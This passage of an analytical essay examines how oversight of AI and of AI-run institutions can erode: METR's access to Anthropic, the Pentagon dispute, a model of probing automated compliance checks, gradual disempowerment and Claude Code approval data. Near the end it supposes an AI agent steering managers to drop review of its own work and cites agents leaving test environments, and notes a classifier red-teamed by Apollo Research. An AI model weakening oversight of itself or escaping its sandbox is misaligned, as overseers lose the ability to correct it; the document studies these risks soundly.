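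| Speed-up, 5 November | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The veto in the October review is the strongest power in the table, but Anthropic didn't use it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

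The November reviews had better terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

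METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because some of the evidence is redacted. METR's published benchmark results give 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of them give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader with only those results could hardly rule out that little had changed. The redacted evidence might not have settled the question either, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

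Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have an ordinary right to protect trade secrets, and here there is also a safety argument for doing so, because helping rivals move faster could make the AI race more dangerous. But almost any good evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same, so this reasoning would justify withholding more as the evidence became more important.

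METR's access still allowed it to correct the public record. The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said a higher true figure seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because a doubling was part of Anthropic's test for its research threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

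Evaluators who depend on a company for access could become gentler in their criticism, a mild form of Rogers's co-optation. There is little sign of this in METR's record with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic gave METR more access afterward. But this is one well-known evaluator's record with one company, and it would not show any criticisms METR withheld.

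Even if an evaluator is completely frank, outsiders still have to rely on its judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop this way because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about what it means. On this view, Anthropic's redactions are a bigger problem than they would be in financial auditing, where an auditor can apply established rules to private accounts.

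### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was on the other side of such a dispute in 2026, when the American government used legal tools against a limit Anthropic had placed on its own product. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These terms gave a party outside the military a say in how it used an AI system, although that party was an unelected private company.

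Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of the dispute. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

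President Trump and Hegseth also went beyond the department's own purchases. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), they ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

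Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). Both concern sabotage and similar interference with government systems. The older one refers to interference by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person".

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the designation under the older statute |
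| 8 April | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| Late August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic |
| 25 September | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |

In August, Lin called the government's record "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the finding that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". In September, the D.C. Circuit's majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and that Hegseth had violated neither the 2018 act nor the Constitution. The rulings concern different statutes and partly different measures, so both could stand. But the judges also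 interpreted the same events differently, and it is still disputed whether the government meant to punish Anthropic.

The government had a reasonable argument for at least part of what it did. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon argued that the military couldn't rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views. Any customer may refuse to buy on a supplier's terms, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. If the Pentagon had only ended the contract and bought another model, this would have been ordinary procurement.

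That argument doesn't explain the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which would have hurt the company without making any military system more reliable. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic also pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use Claude. By May, officials were looking for ways to adopt Anthropic's newer Mythos model against cyber threats.

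The government's conduct fits two of Rogers's tactics, at least in form. It withdrew public money from a company that had refused a demand, and it used an urgent national security procedure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. The majority accepted the immediate action as lawful, so under current law the government did not abuse its emergency power.

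Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

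The designation was costly enough to deter other companies. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what could count as a risk.

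Yet the pressure didn't make Anthropic drop its limits, and it led former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians to file briefs supporting the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The people most likely to be deterred are executives at other AI companies, who negotiate their military contracts in private. If one of them accepted "any lawful use", outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the pressure was the reason, because Hegseth had ordered that language before the dispute with Anthropic became public and the company might have agreed to it anyway.

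## Automated compliance checks inherited by a new government

A government that wants to use its agencies against opponents normally needs many officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Agencies that hand routine decisions to AI need fewer of those officials. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what could happen when such an agency comes under new leaders, applying Scheppele's idea of autocratic legalism to everyday administration.

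In this argument, an agency adds a compliance layer to a language model because the model's answers vary and are hard to defend in court. The layer's thresholds, rules and records turn each uncertain answer into a decision to pass or flag an action. This makes current officials easier to supervise, but a later government inherits the layer and can learn which actions it passes. The argument models the AI as an obedient tool with no aims of its own.

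### How the model works

The model has three stages. First, legislators and agency heads set safeguards, which change slowly because they depend on statutes, staff and budgets. Next, under pressure to cut costs and delays, institutions decide how much work to route through AI and how far to standardise the checks. They act in good faith and allow for some chance that an autocrat will later take over. Finally, a new executive, democratic or autocratic, inherits the system.

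Peterson divides an executive's possible actions into clearly permissible, clearly impermissible and contested. Fining a factory for a proven leak would be clearly permissible, and jailing an editor without charge would be clearly impermissible. Auditing mostly charities that criticise the government, with a plausible reason for each audit, might be contested. The compliance layer passes or flags every action, and a flag delays it, sends it back for revision or blocks it. A pass is only an administrative judgement, so a contested action can go ahead before any court has decided whether it is lawful.

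An autocratic successor can break the rules openly, but good records make this easier to detect and reverse. It can also work within the rules by having officials draft a contested action, see whether it passes the automated check and, if it fails, change its wording, timing or justification and try again. In the main version of the model, the successor can attempt both, and democratic control fails if either succeeds.

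The success of the second route depends on:

- scale, the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, because each decision point is another place to try
- codification, the degree to which the checks are uniform and repeatable, because a justification that passed once will then probably pass again elsewhere
- safeguards, which limit the number of attempts, separate the people who evaluate actions from those who carry them out, and let outsiders challenge and reverse a bad decision quickly.

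An agency that automates more of its work tends to codify more of its decisions and leave fewer to individual judgement, because its staff can examine only so many borderline cases. Staff shortages reduce that number, as Will (2026) reports from the US Agriculture Department in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

### The threshold

Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a successor who can make a thousand independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Peterson's main condition states when the risk from such repeated attempts stays tolerable:

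μ₀ + η × x × s ≤ −ln(1 − p)

- x is scale, from 0 towards 1.
- s is codification, from 0 to 1.
- μ₀ is the number of successful abuses within the rules to expect even without a standardised system.
- η is the number that a fully standardised system covering every decision would add.
- p is the highest chance of successful abuse that the designers will accept, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Stronger safeguards reduce both μ₀ and η. The left side is the expected total number of successful abuses. The right side is the acceptable chance of at least one success, converted to an expected number.

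In the model, an agency can cross this threshold through a series of small, reasonable expansions. This result holds under any formula in which abuse within the rules becomes more likely as scale and codification grow, provided the check is stable and officials can learn from its answers. The model also treats decision points as independent. If agencies share software, a way of abusing the rules that works in one may work in others, and the formula would understate the danger.

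### When more codification raises the risk

The second result is that reforms that both add records and standardise decisions can, beyond some point, increase the total risk. Early reforms make blatant abuse much harder. Later ones add less deterrence, because the records are already good, but they continue to make the check more predictable.

An example with invented numbers shows the reversal. Suppose an agency routes 60 per cent of its decisions through the system, μ₀ is 0.05 and η is 0.5. Suppose also that open abuse succeeds with probability 0.5 × e^(−3s), so that it succeeds half the time without codification and its chance of success falls steeply as codification rises.

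| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 21% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 30% | 31% |

Total risk is lowest when codification is about 0.57. Going from 0.3 to full codification nearly eliminates open abuse but leaves total risk unchanged. If the designers accept at most a 20 per cent chance of abuse within the rules, the right side of the condition is 0.223. At codification of 0.6, the left side is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.23, which puts the agency slightly above the threshold.

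This reversal depends on two assumptions besides diminishing deterrence. One is that record-keeping and standardisation increase together. When Peterson separates them, better records always reduce the risk and more standardisation always raises it, so there is no turning point. The other is that codification leaves most contested cases unresolved. Clearer rules might settle many of them, and if they settled enough, the reversal would disappear.

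### Why a temporary expansion is hard to undo

A budget crisis or a backlog can push an agency over the threshold even if its safeguards stay the same. The third result is that a later democratic government may repair only part of the damage. It wants to keep the records and the capacity, so it tries to make the checks less uniform and their feedback harder to reuse. Each further repair takes at least as much effort as the last, but the benefit shrinks as the risk falls.

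In the example, a government that inherited full codification would have to cut standardisation to about 0.58 to return below the 20 per cent line. If it stopped at 0.8, the chance of abuse within the rules would still be 25 per cent.

This is the weakest of the three results, because the proof assumes that finishing the repair isn't worth the effort. It describes the conditions under which a government would stop early but doesn't show how common they are. The amount of effort is at least plausible, since Peterson assumes that larger systems are harder to take apart.

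### How well the model fits real agencies

Peterson's paper contains no data and does not estimate η or any other quantity for a real agency. Evidence exists for parts of the mechanism, but much of it comes from ordinary bureaucracy. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) found that audits in Chile made public bodies less likely to buy through auctions. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many infractions, so officials had a reason to avoid the more transparent procedure.

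J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* describes an experiment in which raising the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 per cent cut missing spending on village roads from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. But village elites also evaded the audits by hiring more of their relatives, which auditors found harder to detect. The audits were still worthwhile on these figures, and Peterson does not argue against auditing.

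Peterson accepts that people can learn to get round rules without AI. The paper argues for treating AI differently because one general-purpose system can cover many kinds of work, and because its unpredictability pushes agencies to standardise the checks around it. Such a system also has no colleagues who might leak or refuse.

A bigger difficulty for the model is that a new government may rewrite the check. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a scoring tool that recommends whether to detain immigrants while their cases proceed. In 2017, the agency changed the tool so that it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the change cut releases from around 10 to around 5 per cent of decisions. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who still ordered a release.

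*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) examines New York cases and finds that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, just after President Trump took office, and that the algorithm changed in June. The Obama administration had already removed the tool's option to recommend bond in 2015. Koulish and Evans argue that the resulting blanket detention broke a legal duty to decide each case individually, so its lawfulness is disputed.

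Neither administration had to learn what would pass, because each controlled the tool. Peterson's mechanism matters more where a statute or an independent body prevents the government from rewriting the check, or where rewriting it would attract attention. Elsewhere, who can change the check may matter more than how predictable it is.

### Six government systems

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that could assist authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. Four of the cases are relevant to Peterson's argument.

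American police who search Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras have to log a reason. Investigations found that the reasons were often too vague for a useful audit. Users can easily learn to enter a reason that satisfies the rule but gives an auditor almost no information.

Human review can become just as superficial. Israel's military says its analysts verify the targets that a system called Lavender identifies in Gaza, but investigative reports described analysts spending about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. Peterson treats human discretion as a possible source of resistance, but reviewers under pressure to work this fast are unlikely to resist much.

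Moscow introduced Sfera to let passengers pay metro fares by facial recognition. By 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. A Russian law restricting the use of biometric data exempts law enforcement. The case supports Peterson's concern that systems introduced for convenience can be put to political use, although Russia had not changed governments.

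A government can sometimes stop using an automated system completely, as Amsterdam did with SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud. The city tested it and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. Officials dismantled it, the only one of the six systems they formally dismantled, citing evidence that it performed worse than the existing process. Abandoning a pilot is much easier than removing a system that a whole agency depends on, so this case is compatible with Peterson's third result.

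None of these cases documents a new government learning to exploit its predecessor's automated compliance checks. Sania and colleagues chose to look for features that enable abuse before studying those that prevent it, and they warn against generalising from six very different systems.

### Peterson's advice and the signs to look for

Peterson recommends keeping the records that help overseers while making the system harder for insiders to exploit. Agencies should limit how many versions of a proposal political leaders can submit in a given period. An independent body should evaluate proposals, so that the officials who carry out a policy can't use the check to try out proposals. Courts or other reviewers should be able to reverse a contested action before it has lasting effects.

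In the invented example, if safeguards of this kind halved η, the chance of abuse within the rules at full codification would fall from 30 to 18 per cent, and no records would be lost. But limits on resubmission would also slow down honest officials, who use feedback to correct mistakes.

The paper proposes several signs that would support the model:

- After a change of government, contested actions that nevertheless pass review become more common in agencies with broad, standardised AI systems than in similar agencies without them.
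- The difference is largest where officials can revise and resubmit quickly, and smaller where AI only advises.
- After a crisis, agencies keep their audit trails but undo only part of the standardisation, especially where the system is large.
- Internal records show officials repeatedly rewording proposals around the approval criteria or splitting them into a careful sequence.

The last sign is ambiguous, because officials who revise a policy until the lawyers approve it are often just doing their jobs. The comparison between agencies would be more convincing, particularly if the difference appeared only after the change of government.

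### Automated reviews inside AI companies

Peterson's model is about governments, so extending it to AI developers is an inference. The closest documented parallel is at Meta. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. Meta was considering the same approach for reviews of AI safety.

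In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 privacy and risk jobs, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. An internal memo described a move from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process". In Peterson's terms, both scale and codification had increased.

Meta's leaders could rewrite the process at any time, as ICE rewrote its tool. Because product teams can't change it, they have more reason than the leaders do to learn which answers pass, especially since Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

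Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps human experts for novel and complex issues, and audits the automated decisions. These are real safeguards, and there is no public evidence that teams have gamed the new system. How well they work depends on how often a team can change its answers and resubmit, whether the auditors are independent of the product teams, and whether the auditors can reverse a launch.

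Current and former employees say that Meta's agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires it to review products for privacy risks. Automated reviews may satisfy that requirement even if they catch fewer risks than human reviewers did.

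## Could capable AI systems weaken oversight by lawful means

In Peterson's model, AI is an obedient tool, so the danger comes from the officials who inherit it. Discussions of more capable systems often conflate three claims, which differ in who, if anyone, wants less oversight.

| Claim | Who wants less oversight | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to find lawful routes to power | The people giving the instructions | Scenarios based on past backsliding |
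| Oversight shrinks because people hand their checks to AI | Perhaps nobody | Usage data, mostly from software development |
| An AI system reduces oversight of itself by permitted means | The AI system, if it has such an aim | No documented case |

### People who use AI to find lawful routes to power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about illegal seizures of power. But it also argues that AI would make democratic backsliding easier, even if no army used autonomous weapons.

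One reason is that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. Suppose a tax authority is allowed to audit any of 10,000 charities but has the staff for only 200 audits a year. If AI greatly reduced the staff needed for each audit, the authority could audit every charity that criticised the government, every year, without a new law. As with Varol's libel suits, the abuse would lie in the choice of targets.

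Forethought, like Peterson, worries that AI could replace officials who might resist an order, especially in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In one of its scenarios, a popular president equips the whole executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

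Lawful steps could also weaken oversight of the armed forces. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current American law might allow the military to program robot soldiers simply to follow the commander-in-chief. That programming would make it possible to use the robots to close the legislature, even though doing so would be a crime.

The report's other concern is that a leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to find legal loopholes and remove checks one at a time while keeping plausible deniability. Fidesz used such a loophole in 2010 to delete the four-fifths rule on constitution-making. AI could search a whole body of law for similar weaknesses. Opponents with equally good AI could run the same search and try to close the gaps first, so the leader's advantage depends on exclusive access. Amodei estimates that leading American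 companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that no leader has such an advantage now. However, a government that took control of all advanced AI development could create one.

Forethought's scenarios involve AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as political strategy and persuasion. The scenarios are illustrations, and Forethought documents no leader who has used AI in this way. Earlier leaders may not have been held back by a lack of legal ingenuity. Fidesz had capable lawyers, but it needed two-thirds of the seats before it could use the loophole. AI would therefore probably help an incumbent more by winning votes or replacing reluctant officials than by finding gaps in the law.

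### Gradual disempowerment

Oversight could also shrink without anyone wanting it to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed, since a government that relies on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

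The losses can then reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. A firm whose staff check every AI decision will be slower than a rival that has stopped checking, and may lose customers to it. Governments face similar pressure from other governments.

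Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This loss of skills could be the hardest for overseers to reverse. A regulator that wanted to take back a task from AI after ten years might find that nobody could still do it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the formal institutions to survive in the milder version of this future. People still vote and oversight boards still meet, but the boards struggle to control the many AI systems that carry out policy, and may need other AI systems to review those systems.

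Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. Forethought uses the same comparison. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Having strong institutions before the money arrives seems to matter a great deal.

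#### The critics

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson disputes much of the argument that people could gradually lose power to AI. Even if people no longer earned wages, some would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and agree among themselves to prevent it. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either assume misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Davidson guesses that a world where AI is aligned but everyone loses power anyway is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

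Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since a well-aligned system might make better decisions than people. And because the process is gradual, people would have time to study it and respond.

One of the paper's authors partly answers this in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. If several small states in an arms race each had a faithful AI diplomat, the diplomats might still fail to reach a settlement, for example because each tried to commit to a threat before the others did. The author isn't certain of this and leaves open whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable.

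Defenders of the paper also doubt that formal power would still bring real control. An AI system in a ministry might serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the king has no say in how they do it. But British kings lost that power largely through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

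This dispute matters much less for AI oversight than one might expect, because Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence while a small elite kept it, even without the elite trying to seize power. The people who lost influence would include most of those who now oversee AI from outside, such as voters, journalists and researchers.

Being able to respond later is also less reassuring if the people who would respond are losing influence in the meantime. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training in 2026, so interruptions are possible, though these were short.

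### How people use their power to approve

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still take part in it.

Software developers already work in such teams, and there is good data on how closely they check their AI partners. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default it used to ask permission before every change to a file and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how users responded:

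- They approved 97 per cent of these requests.
- They began 25 per cent of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off.
- By June 2026, about 48 per cent of active command-line users had set a standing rule that in practice let the agent run almost any command.
- When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans.

In February, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported on an Anthropic study in which new users let an AI agent work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and gave it more freedom as they gained experience.

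Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

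Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change it was making, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

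Claude Code's auto mode went from an option to the default in less than five months. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released it as a research preview on 24 March and to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic announced the same change for most other Claude apps. The company announced each step, and users can switch back.

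This change is documented, and there is no sign that anyone intended it to weaken oversight, since users mainly wanted fewer interruptions. Whether it did weaken oversight depends on what the old approvals were for. They were bad at stopping dangerous commands, and the classifier is probably better at that. But even a quick look at each command helped people somewhat to learn what an agent was doing, and users now see fewer commands.

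The check has also moved from thousands of users to the company that makes the agent. If the classifier has a blind spot, it affects every user. Outside testing can partly offset this risk. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented examples, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people remain useful when they have a real decision to make. Anthropic still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

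Google's figures show how much work one AI developer now delegates to AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25 per cent of the company's new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent by the time of the article, and that human developers review it. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research but "humans remain involved".

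Involvement is a weak measure of oversight, since the Claude Code users who approved 97 per cent of requests were also involved. It would be more informative to know how often Google's reviewers rejected or substantially changed AI-written code, and whether that rate fell as the amount of code grew.

### AI systems that stay within the rules

An AI system might also reduce oversight of itself while doing only what its operators and the law allow. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut costs. The agent recommends ending a manual review of its own work and supports this with accurate figures. The managers agree, and the agent drafts the new policy. Nobody has broken a rule, and the advice may be good. To show that the agent was trying to reduce oversight, an investigator would need evidence that it favoured such changes more than the task could explain. The investigator could look for this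 by asking the agent for the same advice about another developer's system and comparing the answers.

There is no publicly documented case of an AI system weakening oversight by lawful means. In the known incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, agents left their test environments and entered other systems without authorisation. They show that agents can get round restrictions, but give little evidence of whether agents would work patiently within the rules. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes the lack of a documented case less reassuring.

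#### Companies run by software

Only people and organisations can own property or sign contracts, so an AI system cannot lawfully do either in its own name. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a possible workaround. A person forms a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The company is still a legal person, but software now directs it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would be hard to ban, because their founders could register them wherever the law was most permissive.

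The scheme has practical weaknesses. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and banks usually want to know which people control an account. A person also has to set the company up, and investigators could look for that person.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws block the most direct route, but they don't clearly stop Bayern's route, in which the company, not the program, is the legal person.

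#### Influence without legal status

An AI system wouldn't need legal status to influence regulation. American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people in a follow-up test could not reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew them. A person directed the AI in this case, and agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments instead of counting them. But officials who receive far more comments than they can read may ask AI to summarise them, which would give AI another part of the review.

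Advising lawmakers could give an AI system more influence than owning a company would. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A small bias in that advice could affect many statutes, all lawfully approved by elected lawmakers.

### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their users order them. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users but willing to break the law for them. A law-following agent would refuse to hack a political rival or falsify election results.

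A law-following AI system would, by design, not refuse a lawful step. It could have helped Fidesz draft the amendment that removed the four-fifths rule. Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law, but warns that some dangerous acts may be legal, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. It is also unclear what a law-following system should do when the law is ambiguous and the parties disagree about what it means.

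The rule would still make lawful erosion slower and easier to see. A leader whose AI systems refused illegal orders would have to change the law first, which normally requires a vote and a published text. Opponents could then object to the change before the leader acted on it. The rule helps much less when the leader already controls the legislature.

### Anthropic's test of legitimacy

Anthropic has tried to reach some of the lawful cases too. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the model should behave and that the company uses in training. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. It also tells Claude that its support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider:

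- process, meaning whether people gain or use the power by methods widely recognised as fair, or by fraud, coercion or evasion of legal limits
- accountability, meaning whether courts, elections, the press or other institutions can still check it
- transparency, meaning whether they act openly or rely on concealment.

Hungary's 2011 retirement law for judges shows how hard it would be to apply the tests of process, transparency and accountability. If a government official had asked Claude to draft it, the process and transparency would have looked acceptable, because an elected parliament would vote on a public bill. The problem was accountability, since the governing majority had a large say in who replaced the retired judges. To see that, Claude would have needed to know the appointment rules and recognise why they mattered. The age limit that Tisza restored in 2026 would raise a similar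 question.

If a private company's model refused too readily, for example by declining to draft a lawful bill, an elected government might reasonably object, much as the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use. Anthropic can also revise the constitution at any time, as it has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Overseers would learn only part of what they need to know by testing whether a model refuses single requests. Forethought recommends that several independent groups test models in a very wide range of situations. It also notes that some help with a power grab looks just like legal activities such as lobbying, and that the pattern may appear only over many sessions. An official could ask for a retirement law one month and new appointment rules the next, and a model that saw each request alone might reasonably help with both.

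Forethought therefore also wants developers to log how people use their models and review the logs for patterns, taking account of each user's role and duties. Reviewers would then be more likely to notice lawful steps that together weaken oversight. But the logs would also let an AI company read the drafts of governments and opposition parties, so someone outside the company would have to control how it used them.

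## Which warning signs carry over to AI

The seven warning signs come from research on elected leaders who wanted to stay in power. Most of the people in the AI cases never stood for election, and some only wanted fewer interruptions at work, so a sign may mean something different in these cases. In the table, "present" means only that a case shows the sign, not that oversight became weaker or that anyone wanted it to.

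| Sign | Safety frameworks | OpenAI's corporate form | AI laws | Critics and evaluators | Delegated checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of the referees | Absent: companies judged themselves from the start | Present: nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board | Unclear: companies help write the EU's technical standards | Unclear: developers control access, but METR still criticised Anthropic | Present: ICE rewrote the tool that advised its officers |
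| Change to the amendment rules first | Absent: companies could already amend them alone | Absent: the 2025 agreement made some changes harder | Unclear: preemption would stop states changing their own rules, but has not passed | Absent: existing powers were enough | Absent: whoever ran the check could already change it |
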